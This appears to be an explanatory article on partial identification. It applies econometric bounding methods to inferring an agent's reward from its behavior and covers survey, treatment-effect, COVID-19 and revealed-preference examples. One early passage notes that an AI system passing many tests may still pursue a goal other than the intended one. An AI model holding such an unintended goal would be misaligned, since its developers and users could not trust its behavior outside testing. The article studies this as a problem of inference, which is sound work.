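# Partial identification of an agent's goals: reporting every objective that fits the observed behavior

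## Why observed behavior fits many goals

Partial identification means reporting every value of an unknown quantity that fits the data and the stated assumptions, rather than one best estimate. Econometricians developed it for questions that their data could narrow but not answer. Inferring the goal of an agent (a person, an animal, a robot) from its behavior raises the same problem, because behavior that serves one goal usually serves others too. Two goals can both fit everything the agent has done so far but imply different actions next.

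This difficulty matters for the safety of AI systems. A system may do the right thing in thousands of tests, but the results will normally fit other goals besides the one its developer intended. The developer can conclude only what is true under every goal that fits.

### One unknown penalty

A warehouse robot's reward for a day is the number of parcels it delivers minus λ times the number of vases it breaks. An observer knows this formula and knows that the robot always takes an option with the highest reward, but does not know λ.

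On Monday the robot can take a wide aisle and deliver 9 parcels without breaking anything, or take a narrow aisle and deliver 10 but break a vase. It takes the wide aisle. If λ is the robot's penalty for breaking a vase, measured in parcels, then 9 ≥ 10 − λ, so λ is at least 1. On Tuesday pallets block the wide aisle, and the only safe route is a detour that leaves time for 6 parcels. The robot takes the narrow aisle, so 10 − λ ≥ 6 and λ is at most 4.

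The values of λ that fit both days are exactly those from 1 to 4. This range is enough to predict some choices. If breaking a vase would gain the robot 5 parcels, its net gain is 5 − λ, which is at least 1, so it will break the vase. If breaking it would gain only half a parcel, the net gain is at most −0.5, so the robot will not break it. With 2 parcels, the net gain could be anywhere from −2 to 1. A robot with λ = 1.5 would break the vase and one with λ = 3 would not, though both would have behaved identically on Monday and Tuesday.

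The usual practice is to report one number, and the natural choice here is the midpoint, 2.5. It gives the right predictions for 5 parcels and for half a parcel. It also implies that the robot spares the vase for 2 parcels, which the evidence does not support. A reader who receives only the 2.5 cannot tell which of these predictions the evidence supports.

The midpoint also depends on the choice of units. λ counts parcels per vase. If we count vases per parcel instead, the same evidence gives a range from 1/4 to 1, whose midpoint is 0.625. That corresponds to λ = 1.6, at which the robot does break the vase for 2 parcels. So two analysts who both take the midpoint but use different units make opposite predictions from the same data.

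Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects to the habit, across the sciences, of choosing one hypothesis when several fit equally well. He quotes Milton Friedman's advice that the choice must be "to some extent" arbitrary, and complains that Friedman never explained why a scientist should choose at all instead of giving the predictions of every hypothesis that fits.

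A decent reply is that sometimes somebody has to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that must act as an expert would in a new setting, knowing only the expert's past behavior. They propose acting on an average of the fitting goals, arguing that picking any one is too optimistic and planning for the worst can be too cautious. They also found that the obvious average, with equal weight on every reward in a fixed box, favors some ways of behaving over others before any data arrive, which is a more general form of the units problem. Their answer seems reasonable for a stand-in that has to act when 2 parcels are at stake, but it leaves open what the robot itself would do.

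### Two free weights and the all-zero reward

Fixing the value of a parcel at 1 was a convenience. Suppose instead that a parcel is worth *p* and a broken vase costs *v*, with both unknown. Monday's choice now gives 9*p* ≥ 10*p* − *v*, or *v* ≥ *p*. Tuesday's gives 10*p* − *v* ≥ 6*p*, or *v* ≤ 4*p*. The vase weight lies between one and four times the parcel weight. (The two conditions together also force *p* to be zero or more, so the observer need not assume that the robot is not averse to delivering parcels.)

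On a graph with *p* along the bottom and *v* up the side, the fitting pairs fill a wedge between two straight lines through the origin, one with slope 1 and one with slope 4. The wedge is a cone, meaning that multiplying any point in it by a positive number gives another point in it. For example, it contains (1, 2), (10, 20) and (0.001, 0.002), which all produce the same choices in every possible warehouse.

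The tip of the cone is the pair (0, 0). Under this all-zero reward every option is worth the same, so whatever the robot does is optimal. The zero reward therefore fits what the robot did on Monday and Tuesday, and it will fit whatever the robot does on Wednesday. It fits because the observer assumed only that the robot takes *an* option with the highest reward, which allows ties. (The end values λ = 1 and λ = 4 stay in the interval for the same reason.) However, the zero reward merely permits the robot's choices, while λ = 2 predicts them. An observer who assumed some randomness in the robot's choices could better distinguish the zero reward from λ = 2, because a robot with zero reward would split its choices evenly.

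The weights therefore need to be normalized, meaning put on a fixed scale, before their sizes mean anything. Doubling both weights doubles the loss without changing behavior, so "the vase penalty is 3" and "the robot gave up 2 units of reward" are meaningless without a scale. Averages over the cone also fail, because the cone is unbounded. Setting *p* = 1 solves these problems and brings back the interval [1, 4]. It excludes only the zero reward, since any fitting pair with *p* = 0 must also have *v* = 0.

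### The formal vocabulary

Researchers usually model an agent like the robot with a Markov decision process. A state fully describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, what it carries and which vases are whole. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as turning left. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and formally represents the goal. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*.

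A policy gives the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A policy's value is the average discounted reward it collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible value. The warehouse example compares daily totals rather than individual steps, but the same reasoning applies when each route is a long sequence of moves.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, an ambiguity they called degeneracy. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell had already remarked in 1998 that even perfect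 information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward.

Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards that fit a known policy. For a finite problem, this set is defined by a list of linear inequalities like the two in the warehouse. They then suggested heuristics for choosing one reward from the set, preferring a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. A similar heuristic for the robot would choose λ to make the smaller of the two margins, λ − 1 and 4 − λ, as large as possible, which again gives 2.5. That choice reflects the analyst's preference for sharp separation, not evidence about the robot.

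In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) sort the ambiguity by its cause. A constant reward makes all behavior optimal. Some changes to a reward, such as rescaling, leave its incentives unchanged. The observed behavior may also be too uninformative to distinguish two rewards with different incentives, as with λ = 1.5 and λ = 3.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, just as converting dollars to cents doesn't change which of two prices is higher. Adding a fixed amount *c* to the reward of every state doesn't change the ranking either, provided the task never ends. With discount factor γ, every policy then gains the same bonus, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). One way to remove both freedoms is to subtract the smallest reward and divide by the range, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3,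 2/3, 1), and to set any constant reward to zero.

No sequence of experiments, however, rules out the zero reward. Amin and Singh argue that no algorithm can get around this. An agent that cares about nothing may behave exactly as an agent with a real goal would, so a method that always recognized indifference would have to misread some agents that do have goals. Their definition of success therefore requires the right answer only when the true reward is not constant. This exclusion is harmless for most purposes, but it is an assumption rather than something learned from the data.

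Normalizations differ in how they handle rewards under which every policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. This fixes the scale but still admits the reward that spreads the 1 evenly over all pairs. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so the method needs further steps to avoid selecting it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) caps the length of the weight vector at 1 so that the volume of the fitting region can be measured. The cap still admits the zero reward, along with a scaled-down copy of every other fitting reward.

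How much behavior reveals about an agent's goals depends on which choices it includes. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) computes which reward weights fit an agent's behavior on a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, with one weight per color. The full optimal policy implies that both weights are negative and that grey is bad enough for the agent to walk around it. A single demonstration from a poorly chosen starting cell shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, so the two colors could be equally bad. One that starts in the top right corner, where the route through the grey cell is shorter, reveals as much as the full policy.

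### What more data removes, and what it leaves

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data, so more of that data cannot distinguish them. The identified set contains every value of an unknown that would be consistent with the stated assumptions and the data, even if the data were unlimited. If the observer sees only the robot's choices on Monday and Tuesday, λ = 2 and λ = 3 are observationally equivalent, and the identified set for λ is [1, 4]. Economists use the term point identification when the set contains a single value. In their review *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, Kline and Tamer (2022) argue that this case has received too much attention, and that analysts should start from assumptions they find plausible and work out what follows, even if the answer is a range.

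The words "taken as unlimited" separate uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty that it would not. Suppose the observer does not know exactly how many parcels the narrow aisle allows, and a handful of runs puts the average somewhere between 9.6 and 10.4. At 9.6 the two choices imply a λ between 0.6 and 3.6, and at 10.4 a λ between 1.4 and 4.4. More runs settle the average at 10 and the interval at [1, 4]. The interval is 3 units wide in each case because its width is the gap between the two safe alternatives, 9 parcels and 6, so more runs through the narrow aisle would not shrink it.

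Statisticians call the first problem, working out the average, estimation, and the second identification. Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, distinguished them by imagining that the number of observations could grow without limit and asking what would still be unknown. *A general theory of identification* (2020) says that statistical inference concerns how to learn from data, while identification concerns what there is to learn from it.

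Koopmans's own example was a market in which economists see only prices and quantities, which are determined by a demand line and a supply line that both shift at random. He imagined a prankster who adds two thirds of the true demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as demand. If the false demand line slopes the right way, no number of observations can reveal the substitution, because all data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the mixture. Data on rainfall can reveal it if rain affects the supply of a crop and economists are willing to assume that it has no direct effect on demand. The mixture would then include rainfall, which the true demand equation does not.

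Koopmans called a parameter identifiable if it has the same value in every equivalent structure. By that definition, the robot's response to an offer of 5 parcels is identifiable, but λ is not.

The warehouse result also depended on assumptions. Suppose the robot may also care about its battery, and the charge used on the Tuesday detour reduces its reward by *b* units. Then 10 − λ ≥ 6 − *b*, so λ can be as high as 4 + *b*. If the observer knows only that *b* is not negative, every λ from 1 upward fits. The prediction about 5 parcels then no longer follows, but the prediction about half a parcel still does, because it depends only on Monday's behavior.

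A new kind of observation does shrink the set. If the observer arranges a day on which breaking a vase gains exactly 2 parcels, the robot's choice narrows the interval to [1, 2] or to [2, 4]. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, argues that in social research, larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers already make, while new kinds of inference need new knowledge or data on different features of the population. When researchers extrapolate, two models can agree wherever there are data and differ elsewhere, and Manski calls an error of that sort "inherently not detectable" from the data in hand. The researcher can judge which model is more plausible or collect data where the models disagree.

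Similar results hold in IRL. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) observe in *Reward Compatibility* that infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations, no matter how many there are. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback within one environment can leave ambiguity that a second environment would remove. In the warehouse, for example, if none of the routes passes a vase, the robot reveals nothing about λ however long it works there. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs fairly few experiments to remove all ambiguity except that of representation, but most people who watch an agent don't have that much freedom.

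A manager may not need to know a robot's exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity does no harm when all the rewards that fit the behavior lead to the same result in the intended use. The manager can already tell whether the robot will smash vases for trivial gains, but not what it would do on a new floor where the narrow aisle saves 2 parcels.

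## Bounds instead of point estimates in econometrics

Economists have reported ranges like the robot's [1, 4] since the 1930s, but the practice was rare for about the first fifty years.

### From Frisch to Manski

In 1934 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch studied regressions in which every variable contains measurement error. Suppose an economist wants to know how much household spending rises with each extra dollar of income, and the records of both contain random mistakes. The mistakes make recorded incomes more spread out than true incomes, with no matching change in spending, so an ordinary regression of spending on income understates the slope. Regressing income on spending and inverting the result overstates it, because now the mistakes in spending do the damage. With *x* for recorded income and *y* for recorded spending, the true slope *b* lies between the two:

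cov(*x*, *y*) / var(*x*) ≤ *b* ≤ var(*y*) / cov(*x*, *y*)

If the variance of *x* is 100, the variance of *y* is 54 and their covariance is 60, the slope lies between 0.6 and 0.9. This assumes that the measurement errors in the two variables are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, credits Frisch with the essentials of the modern approach. Frisch called such an interval a "possibility set" and wrote that an economist could not use the observed correlations to choose a number inside it.

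Others had similar ideas, which were not well received. In 1944 Marschak and Andrews studied production functions, which relate a firm's output to its inputs. They confined the unknown parameters to a region by assuming that firms maximize profit, and shrank the region by assuming that the best firm was between four and five times as good as the worst. Marc Nerlove, reviewing this work in 1965, considered the lack of unique estimates a "fundamental defect" of the method. Manski describes a similar case in survey statistics. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested in 1954 that analysts allow for the largest error that missing answers could cause, but by 1977 Cochran had played down the suggestion because the calculated errors were too large to be useful.

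Charles Manski began the systematic study of such ranges with papers in 1989 and 1990 on missing data and treatment effects. Ho and Rosen (2015), in *Partial Identification in Applied Research*, trace the start of a unified literature to that work. The name "partial identification" came into common use only in the early 2000s.

### A survey with missing answers

A statistics office wants to know what share of all adults has a job. It asks a random sample of adults, and 80% answer. Of those who answer, 60% have a job.

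Call the unknown share among non-respondents *q*. The overall rate is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × *q* = 0.48 + 0.2*q*

The rate is 48% if no non-respondent has a job (*q* = 0) and 68% if all of them do (*q* = 1). These worst-case bounds allow the missing answers to be anything. The interval is 20 points wide because 20% of the answers are missing.

A conventional report would ignore the non-respondents and give 60%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points if the office approached 1,000 people. Approaching 100,000 would cut the margin to about a third of a point, but the true rate could still be 48%. The only way to narrow the worst-case bounds with data is to get a larger share of people to answer. A 95% response rate would reduce the width to 5 points, even in a small survey.

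To bound an average, the method needs some limit on what the missing answers could be. A yes/no answer has one built in, but income does not. If the office wanted average income, the worst-case bounds would have no upper end, because a few non-respondents could have arbitrarily high incomes. The median can be bounded without such a limit. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Partial Identification*, give a formula that, with 80% responding, places the median between the 37.5th and the 62.5th percentile of reported incomes. The 37.5th percentile is the case in which every non-respondent earns less than everyone who answered. The non-respondents are then the bottom 20% of the population, so reaching the median takes another 30% of the population, which is 37.5% of the respondents.

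### The menu of assumptions

The office may be willing to assume something about the non-respondents. Each assumption gives its own answer:

| Assumption about non-respondents | Share of adults with a job |
|---|---|
| None | 48% to 68% |
| No likelier to have a job than respondents | 48% to 60% |
| No likelier, but at least half as likely | 54% to 60% |
| Exactly as likely | 60% |

Tamer calls such a list a menu of estimates. It lets readers see which part of a conclusion comes from the data and which from the analyst's assumptions. The survey data alone imply that fewer than 70% of adults have jobs. To conclude that most adults have jobs, a reader must also assume that more than a tenth of the non-respondents do.

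Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, as they do down this list. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. We can use it to rank these four rows because each assumption implies the one above it, but we can't use it to compare assumptions when neither implies the other. If non-respondents are at least as likely to have jobs as respondents, the range is 60% to 68%, and whether that assumption is more credible than its opposite depends on what we know about people who don't answer surveys. They may be busy at work, or they may be out of work and unwilling to discuss it. Manski doesn't define credibility any further, noting that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" by "believable" and "believable" by "credible".

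Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, starts with the data alone, adds assumptions one at a time, and reports what each contributes. This may produce a single value, but that isn't the aim. Other analysts start with a complete model that yields a single value and then drop the most doubtful assumptions, which is a form of sensitivity analysis.

Many researchers assume that people with missing answers are like the rest. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski argues that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment.

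### Why the data alone never show that a treatment works

Studies of a treatment's effect have the same problem in a worse form, because half of the possible outcomes are always missing. A job seeker either takes a training course or doesn't, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose 40% of job seekers take the course, and a year later 70% of them have jobs, compared with 50% of those who didn't take it. The course's effect is the employment rate if everyone took it minus the rate if no one did. If everyone took it, the 40% who actually did would contribute 0.4 × 70 = 28 points and the other 60% would contribute anything from 0 to 60, for a rate between 28% and 88%. If no one took it, the 60% who actually didn't would contribute 0.6 × 50 = 30 points and the other 40% anything from 0 to 40, for a rate between 30% and 70%. The effect therefore lies between 28 − 70 = −42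 points and 88 − 30 = +58 points.

That interval is 100 percentage points wide, as it would be for any yes/no outcome. The range of possible rates if everyone took the course is as wide as the share of people who didn't take it, and the range if no one took it is as wide as the share who did. Those shares add up to 100%. Before seeing any data, we knew only that the effect was between −100 and +100 points, so the data cut the range in half.

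The interval also always includes zero, because any data on who trains and who finds work are consistent with the course making no difference to anyone. This possibility is the counterpart of the all-zero reward, which fits whatever the warehouse robot does. So without further assumptions, researchers can't even tell from such data whether a treatment helps or harms.

One source of further information is an instrument, a variable that affects who gets the treatment but, by assumption, is unrelated to how people would fare with or without it. Suppose that two employment offices each serve half of the job seekers. One offers the course and 80% of its clients take it, while the other doesn't offer it. If we assume that the offices serve similar people and are otherwise alike, then 50% of job seekers would find jobs without the course, as in the second office. With the course, between 56% and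 76% would find jobs, because the first office's trained clients, 70% of whom found jobs, contribute 0.8 × 70 = 56 points and the remaining fifth would contribute 0 to 20. The effect is then between +6 and +26 points, compared with a range from −42 to +58 when we ignored the offices.

In general, an instrument gives a separate set of bounds for each group, and the true value must lie in all of them. Manski illustrates this with a study of patient survival under three doctors, with bounds of [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If survival rates are the same for each doctor's patients, the common rate lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest interval, [0.4, 0.7], does not affect the result because it contains the whole overlap of the other two.

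Monotonicity assumptions specify the direction of a difference but not its size. One such assumption is that the treatment never hurts. In the training example (ignoring the offices again), this raises the bottom of the range from −42 to 0 and leaves the top at +58. Another is that people who choose the treatment would on average do at least as well as the others if both groups were treated, and also if neither were. Then at most 70% of the untrained would have found jobs with the course, and at least 50% of the trained would have found jobs without it, so the effect is at most 20 points. With both assumptions, the range is 0 to 20. Its upper limit is the simple difference between 70% and 50%, which a naive analyst would report as the effect.

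Manski and Pepper used this pair of assumptions in 2000 to study the return to schooling. Imbens and Wooldridge report that the resulting upper bound for four years of college was 0.397 in log earnings, or about 10% a year. Some published point estimates were higher. Unless sampling error explains the gap, either those estimates are too high or one of the two assumptions is false.

### Sharp sets, outer sets and moment inequalities

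The survey bounds are sharp, meaning they contain no value that the data and assumptions rule out. Every rate from 48% to 68% corresponds to some possible *q*. A rate of 55%, for example, would mean that 35% of the non-respondents have jobs.

An outer set contains every value in the sharp set and possibly some others. It usually results from ignoring part of what we know. In the survey, the share of adults with a job is between 48% and 68%, and the share without one is between 32% and 52%. An analyst who forgot that the two shares must add up to 100%, and added the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together, would conclude that the total is between 80% and 120%. That range contains the true total, but every other value in it is impossible. The same mistake is much harder to see in complicated models, and Molinari shows that finding the sharp set can take great care even in simple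 ones.

Outer sets are still useful because any claim that is true of every value in an outer set is also true of every value in the sharp set. If the claim fails for some value in the outer set, it may still hold throughout the sharp set, because a finer analysis might exclude that value. Molinari adds that outer sets are worse at exposing false assumptions. If the two employment offices gave bounds that didn't overlap, we would know that the offices differ in some way that matters, but looser bounds might overlap and hide the problem.

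Kline and Tamer warn against making sharpness a goal in itself. A set is sharp only relative to the assumptions researchers write down, and researchers usually believe more than they write down. Researchers may do better with an outer set under assumptions close to their actual beliefs than with a sharp set under different assumptions.

When a model has many unknowns, economists often describe the identified set through moment inequalities. A moment is a population average, and a moment inequality requires some average that depends on the unknowns to be at least zero. The survey gives two such inequalities. If we count every non-respondent as jobless, the average is 0.48, so the true employment rate minus 0.48 must be at least zero. If we count them all as employed, the average is 0.68, so 0.68 minus the true rate must be at least zero. The identified set consists of all the rates that satisfy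 both inequalities.

Ho and Rosen describe a much larger example, Ciliberto and Tamer's 2009 study of airlines. Each observation is a pair of cities, and Ciliberto and Tamer assume that an airline serves a route exactly when doing so is profitable given which rivals fly it. Some routes could support either of two airlines but not both, and this assumption doesn't determine which one will be there. Earlier researchers had added a rule to decide it, such as having the airlines choose in sequence, but Ciliberto and Tamer added none. Suppose that, under some guess about profits, only airline A could survive on 30% of routes, and either A or B could survive alone on another 20%. Then A should be alone on between 30% and 50% of routes. If it is actually alone on 55%, the guess is wrong. Checking every guess this way leaves the set of profit functions that fit the data.

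### Sampling error at the ends of the interval

So far the office has known the shares exactly. With a real sample it can only estimate them, so the ends of the interval are uncertain too. If the office approached 1,000 people, it would need a somewhat wider interval and would have to decide what that interval should contain.

The office could aim for an interval that covers the whole identified set in 95% of samples. Moving each end outward by 1.96 standard errors gives roughly 44.9% to 70.9%. In *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Imbens and Manski (2004) proposed covering the true value instead. This allows a narrower interval, because the true rate can't be at both ends at once. If the true rate is 48%, the office can realistically miss it only by setting the lower end too high, since the upper end is 20 points away. Moving each end outward by 1.645 standard errors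 is then enough, and gives 45.4% to 70.4%.

The shortcut fails when the set is very narrow. If nearly everyone answered, the two ends of the set would almost coincide, and the interval could miss the truth on either side, so it would contain the truth in only about 90% of samples. A sound procedure must reach its stated coverage however narrow the set is, and Tamer's review explains over several pages how econometricians achieve this.

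The shorter interval is enough for a claim about the true rate, such as that it is below 75%, but an analyst who wants to report every rate that remains possible needs the longer one. The choice matters little here, since sampling error adds about 3 points at each end and non-response accounts for the other 20.

### COVID-19 infections in April 2020

In spring 2020, health agencies published daily counts of COVID-19 tests and positive results, but most of the people tested had symptoms or had been near a known case. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, worked out what those counts implied about the share of the population infected so far in Illinois, New York and Italy.

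New York had tested 1.7% of its population by April 6, and 40.8% of the results were positive. Manski and Molinari assumed that every positive result was correct. Negative results were less reliable, so they assumed, based on medical opinion and experience with influenza tests, that between 10% and 40% of the people who tested negative were infected. With no assumption about the 98.3% of New Yorkers who had not been tested, the bounds on the infection rate are more than 98 percentage points wide.

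Their main assumption was that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which has the same form as assuming that non-respondents are no more likely to have jobs than respondents. In New York, 40.8% of tested people were positive, and at most 40% of the other 59.2% were infected despite testing negative. At most 40.8% + 0.4 × 59.2% = 64.5% of tested people were therefore infected, and under the assumption this limit also applies to the whole state. People who tested positive made up 0.7% of the population, and adding a tenth of those who tested negative gives a lower limit of 0.8%. The infection rate in New York was therefore between 0.8% and 64.5%. The bounds were 0.1% to 51.7% for Illinois and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy.

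The bounds also use the fact that the share of people ever infected can't fall, so an upper limit for one date applies to all earlier dates. This made some difference once more days of data came in. The published version of the table, which Goldsmith-Pinkham reproduces in a lecture (*Partial Identification*, 2023), includes data through late April and lowers the upper limit for April 6 to 61.8% in New York and 47.1% in Italy.

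The bounds on fatality were more informative. In Italy, 12.5% of confirmed cases had died by April 6. Manski and Molinari put the rate among all infected people between 0.1% and 8.6%, if the records of deaths were accurate. The reduction from 12.5% to 8.6% comes entirely from assuming that at least a tenth of the negative test results were wrong. Without that assumption, the upper bound would be about 12.5%, because undetected infections can only lower the rate.

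As an illustration, Manski and Molinari also assumed that 25% to 50% of infections cause no symptoms, a guess by Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official. This raised the lower limit for New York from 0.8% to 1.1% and left the upper limit unchanged. They did not endorse the guess, and they saw no credible basis for stronger assumptions. They recommended testing people at random.

### The complaint that bounds are too wide

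Goldsmith-Pinkham shows these results to students while asking why more people don't use the method. He compares the Illinois bounds to a Rorschach test, since readers can see their width as a virtue or a fault. He says that bounds this uninformative are very hard to present in a research paper, and advises using them as a supplement.

The standard reply is that a wide range shows how little the data reveal without further assumptions, and that anyone with a good reason to assume more can get a narrower one. That is correct, but a hospital manager planning beds in April 2020 could have done very little with a range from 0.8% to 64.5%. (Rules for acting on a range, such as minimizing the largest possible regret, are a separate subject.) How useful bounds are depends on the question they are meant to answer. Bounds from the same COVID-19 data were narrow enough to show that Italy's 12.5% overstated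 the danger of an infection, and the college bounds were narrow enough to cast doubt on published estimates.

Some bounds are also narrow to begin with. Honoré and Tamer studied how strongly a person's situation in one period, such as having a job, affects the next, without assuming anything about how people's histories began. Economists had considered this problem nearly intractable. In a simulated case with three periods, the bounds met at a single point when the true effect was 0 and were about 0.1 apart when it was 1.

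David Lee's 2009 study of Job Corps, a US training program, put bounds on the program's effect on wages. Researchers observe wages only for people who have jobs, and training may change who has one. Suppose that 60% of trained people and 54% of untrained people are working. If training never keeps anyone from working, a tenth of the trained workers have jobs only because of it, but researchers can't tell which ones. Leaving out the best-paid tenth and comparing the rest with untrained workers gives a lower bound on the wage effect, and leaving out the worst-paid tenth gives an upper bound. Lee's bounds suggested that the program raised wages.

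Another objection is that every empirical study assumes something, so there is no natural place to stop relaxing assumptions. Tamer would relax the ones that colleagues dispute most and can't test. He also points out that a point estimate comes with a confidence interval, so its users already work with a range. This point is weaker, because a confidence interval shrinks as data accumulate and worst-case bounds don't.

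Many economists respond to the problem by estimating a different effect. In the example with two offices, they would estimate the effect of the course on the people who take it when an office offers it, which is exactly 20 points. This leaves out the fifth of clients who would decline. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, objects that research of this kind lacks policy relevance. That seems too strong, because the estimate is just what the second office needs to decide whether to offer the course. If it did, 80% of clients would take the course, and employment would rise by 16 points. But if the government is thinking of making the course compulsory, the effect on the people who would decline matters too, and we can only say that employment would rise by between 6 and 26 points.

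### Where the approach stands now

Manski calls partial identification a mainstream subfield of econometrics but says that it remains at the fringe of statistics, epidemiology and computer science. Kline and Tamer argue that many standard research designs naturally yield a set of possible values, and that narrowing it to a single value requires extra assumptions that have little to do with the design. Their review covers several general ways to derive such sets, including moment inequalities and random set theory, which Molinari uses to unify many earlier results.

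Applied researchers have been slower to adopt partial identification. Manski blames incentives, because journals and colleagues reward strong, novel findings and the public wants simple recommendations. Ho and Rosen's explanation is that most applied work has used models that yield a single value, so many researchers may not know the alternative. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that compares bounding methods, adds that researchers have little guidance on which method to use and little accessible software. In large models, it can also be hard to compute the boundary of the set of values that fit the data.

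Goldsmith-Pinkham makes an exception for industrial organization, the study of firms and markets, where he thinks bounds are easier to present. The inequalities there often come from assuming that people and firms act in their own interest. In their 2003 study of auctions, Haile and Tamer assumed that no bidder offers more than the item is worth to them, and that no bidder lets a rival win at a price they would have been willing to beat. Under these assumptions, a bidder who stops at $80 when the item sells for $100 must value it at between $80 and about $100. They applied this reasoning to US Forest Service timber auctions and bounded the best reserve price, the minimum that the seller should accept, without assuming any particular bidding strategy.

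## What economists can recover about preferences from choices

Haile and Tamer used bidders' behavior to put bounds on what the bidders wanted, without a formula for their tastes. Economists have drawn similar inferences from ordinary shopping since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. Samuelson reasoned that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they like the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, they like the first strictly more, because they could have bought the other and had money left for something extra.

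### Afriat's theorem

Suppose that in week 1 apples and loaves of bread cost $1 each, and a shopper spends $10 on 4 apples and 6 loaves (basket A). In week 2 bread goes up to $2, and the shopper spends $18 on 14 apples and 2 loaves (basket B). Basket B would have cost $16 in week 1, more than the shopper spent, so the week 1 choice doesn't show which basket the shopper prefers. But A would have cost only $16 in week 2, so the shopper prefers B to A.

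If the shopper had instead bought 9 loaves and no apples in week 2, no stable preference could explain both purchases. The 9 loaves would have cost $9 in week 1, when the shopper chose A, and A would have cost $16 in week 2, when the shopper chose the 9 loaves.

The general condition is the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y if the shopper bought X when Y cost no more than they spent, or if a chain of such purchases leads from X to Y. If X is revealed preferred to Y, the axiom requires that the shopper never bought Y when X cost less than they spent.

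Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the axiom is the only condition a shopper with stable preferences has to satisfy. A finite list of purchases satisfies it if and only if some utility function (a rule giving a number to each basket) makes every purchase the best affordable one. The theorem covers only utility functions under which the shopper always wants more of something. Without that requirement, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit any purchases, just as the all-zero reward fits anything the warehouse robot does.

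Afriat also turned the question into a set of inequalities. The purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when we can find a utility U for each basket and a positive number λ for each week such that, for every pair of purchases *i* and *j*,

U*ⱼ* ≤ U*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × (cost of basket *j* at week *i*'s prices − amount spent in week *i*)

Each λ is the extra utility from one more dollar in the corresponding week. For the shopper, the inequalities reduce to 2λ₂ ≤ U(B) − U(A) ≤ 6λ₁. If both λs are 1 and U(A) is 0, any U(B) from 2 to 6 satisfies them. With U(B) = 4, one of the many utility functions that fit is the smaller of *a* + *b* − 10 and *a* + 2*b* − 14, where *a* is the number of apples and *b* the number of loaves.

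### Bounds on an indifference curve

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to use purchase data to recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a formula for utility. An indifference curve joins baskets that a shopper likes equally. Purchase data let us put bounds on the curve through a given basket, but not determine it exactly.

Suppose the shopper has 4 loaves instead of the 6 in A, and needs enough apples to be exactly as well off as with A. They need at least 6, because they could have bought 6 apples and 4 loaves for $10 in week 1 but chose A. They need fewer than 14, because 14 apples and 4 loaves are better than B, which is better than A. We can lower that limit if the shopper likes a mixture of two baskets at least as much as the worse of them. The basket halfway between A and B has 9 apples and 4 loaves, so it must then be at least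 as good as A, and the number of apples needed is between 6 and 9.

The assumption about mixtures is common, but these data can't test it. Afriat's theorem implies that if any utility function fits the purchases, one that favors mixtures fits them too. So a reader who doubts the assumption should use the range from 6 to 14.

The same reasoning gives forecasts. Suppose that in week 3 apples cost $2, bread costs $3 and the shopper spends $26, exactly the cost of A. If the shopper bought fewer than 4 apples, the new basket would have cost less than $10 in week 1, when they preferred A. Choosing it over A now would violate the axiom, so the shopper will buy at least 4 apples. The budget allows up to 13, and the two earlier purchases don't lower that limit.

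Purchases at new prices could narrow these ranges, but even unlimited price variation would not determine the utility numbers. Any increasing transformation of a utility function ranks the baskets in the same order, so the shopper's choices show that they prefer B to A, but not by how much.

The bounds also depend on the shopper having one stable ranking. Some people's choices never conflict when compared two at a time but form a cycle over three or more purchases. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that Varian's method may not be informative enough for such people, and propose bounds that use a separate "local" utility function for each pairwise comparison.

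### Rust's bus engines

It is harder to infer preferences from choices that affect later decisions, such as keeping an old engine running, than from a shopper's choice of apples, which hardly affects what they can buy next week.

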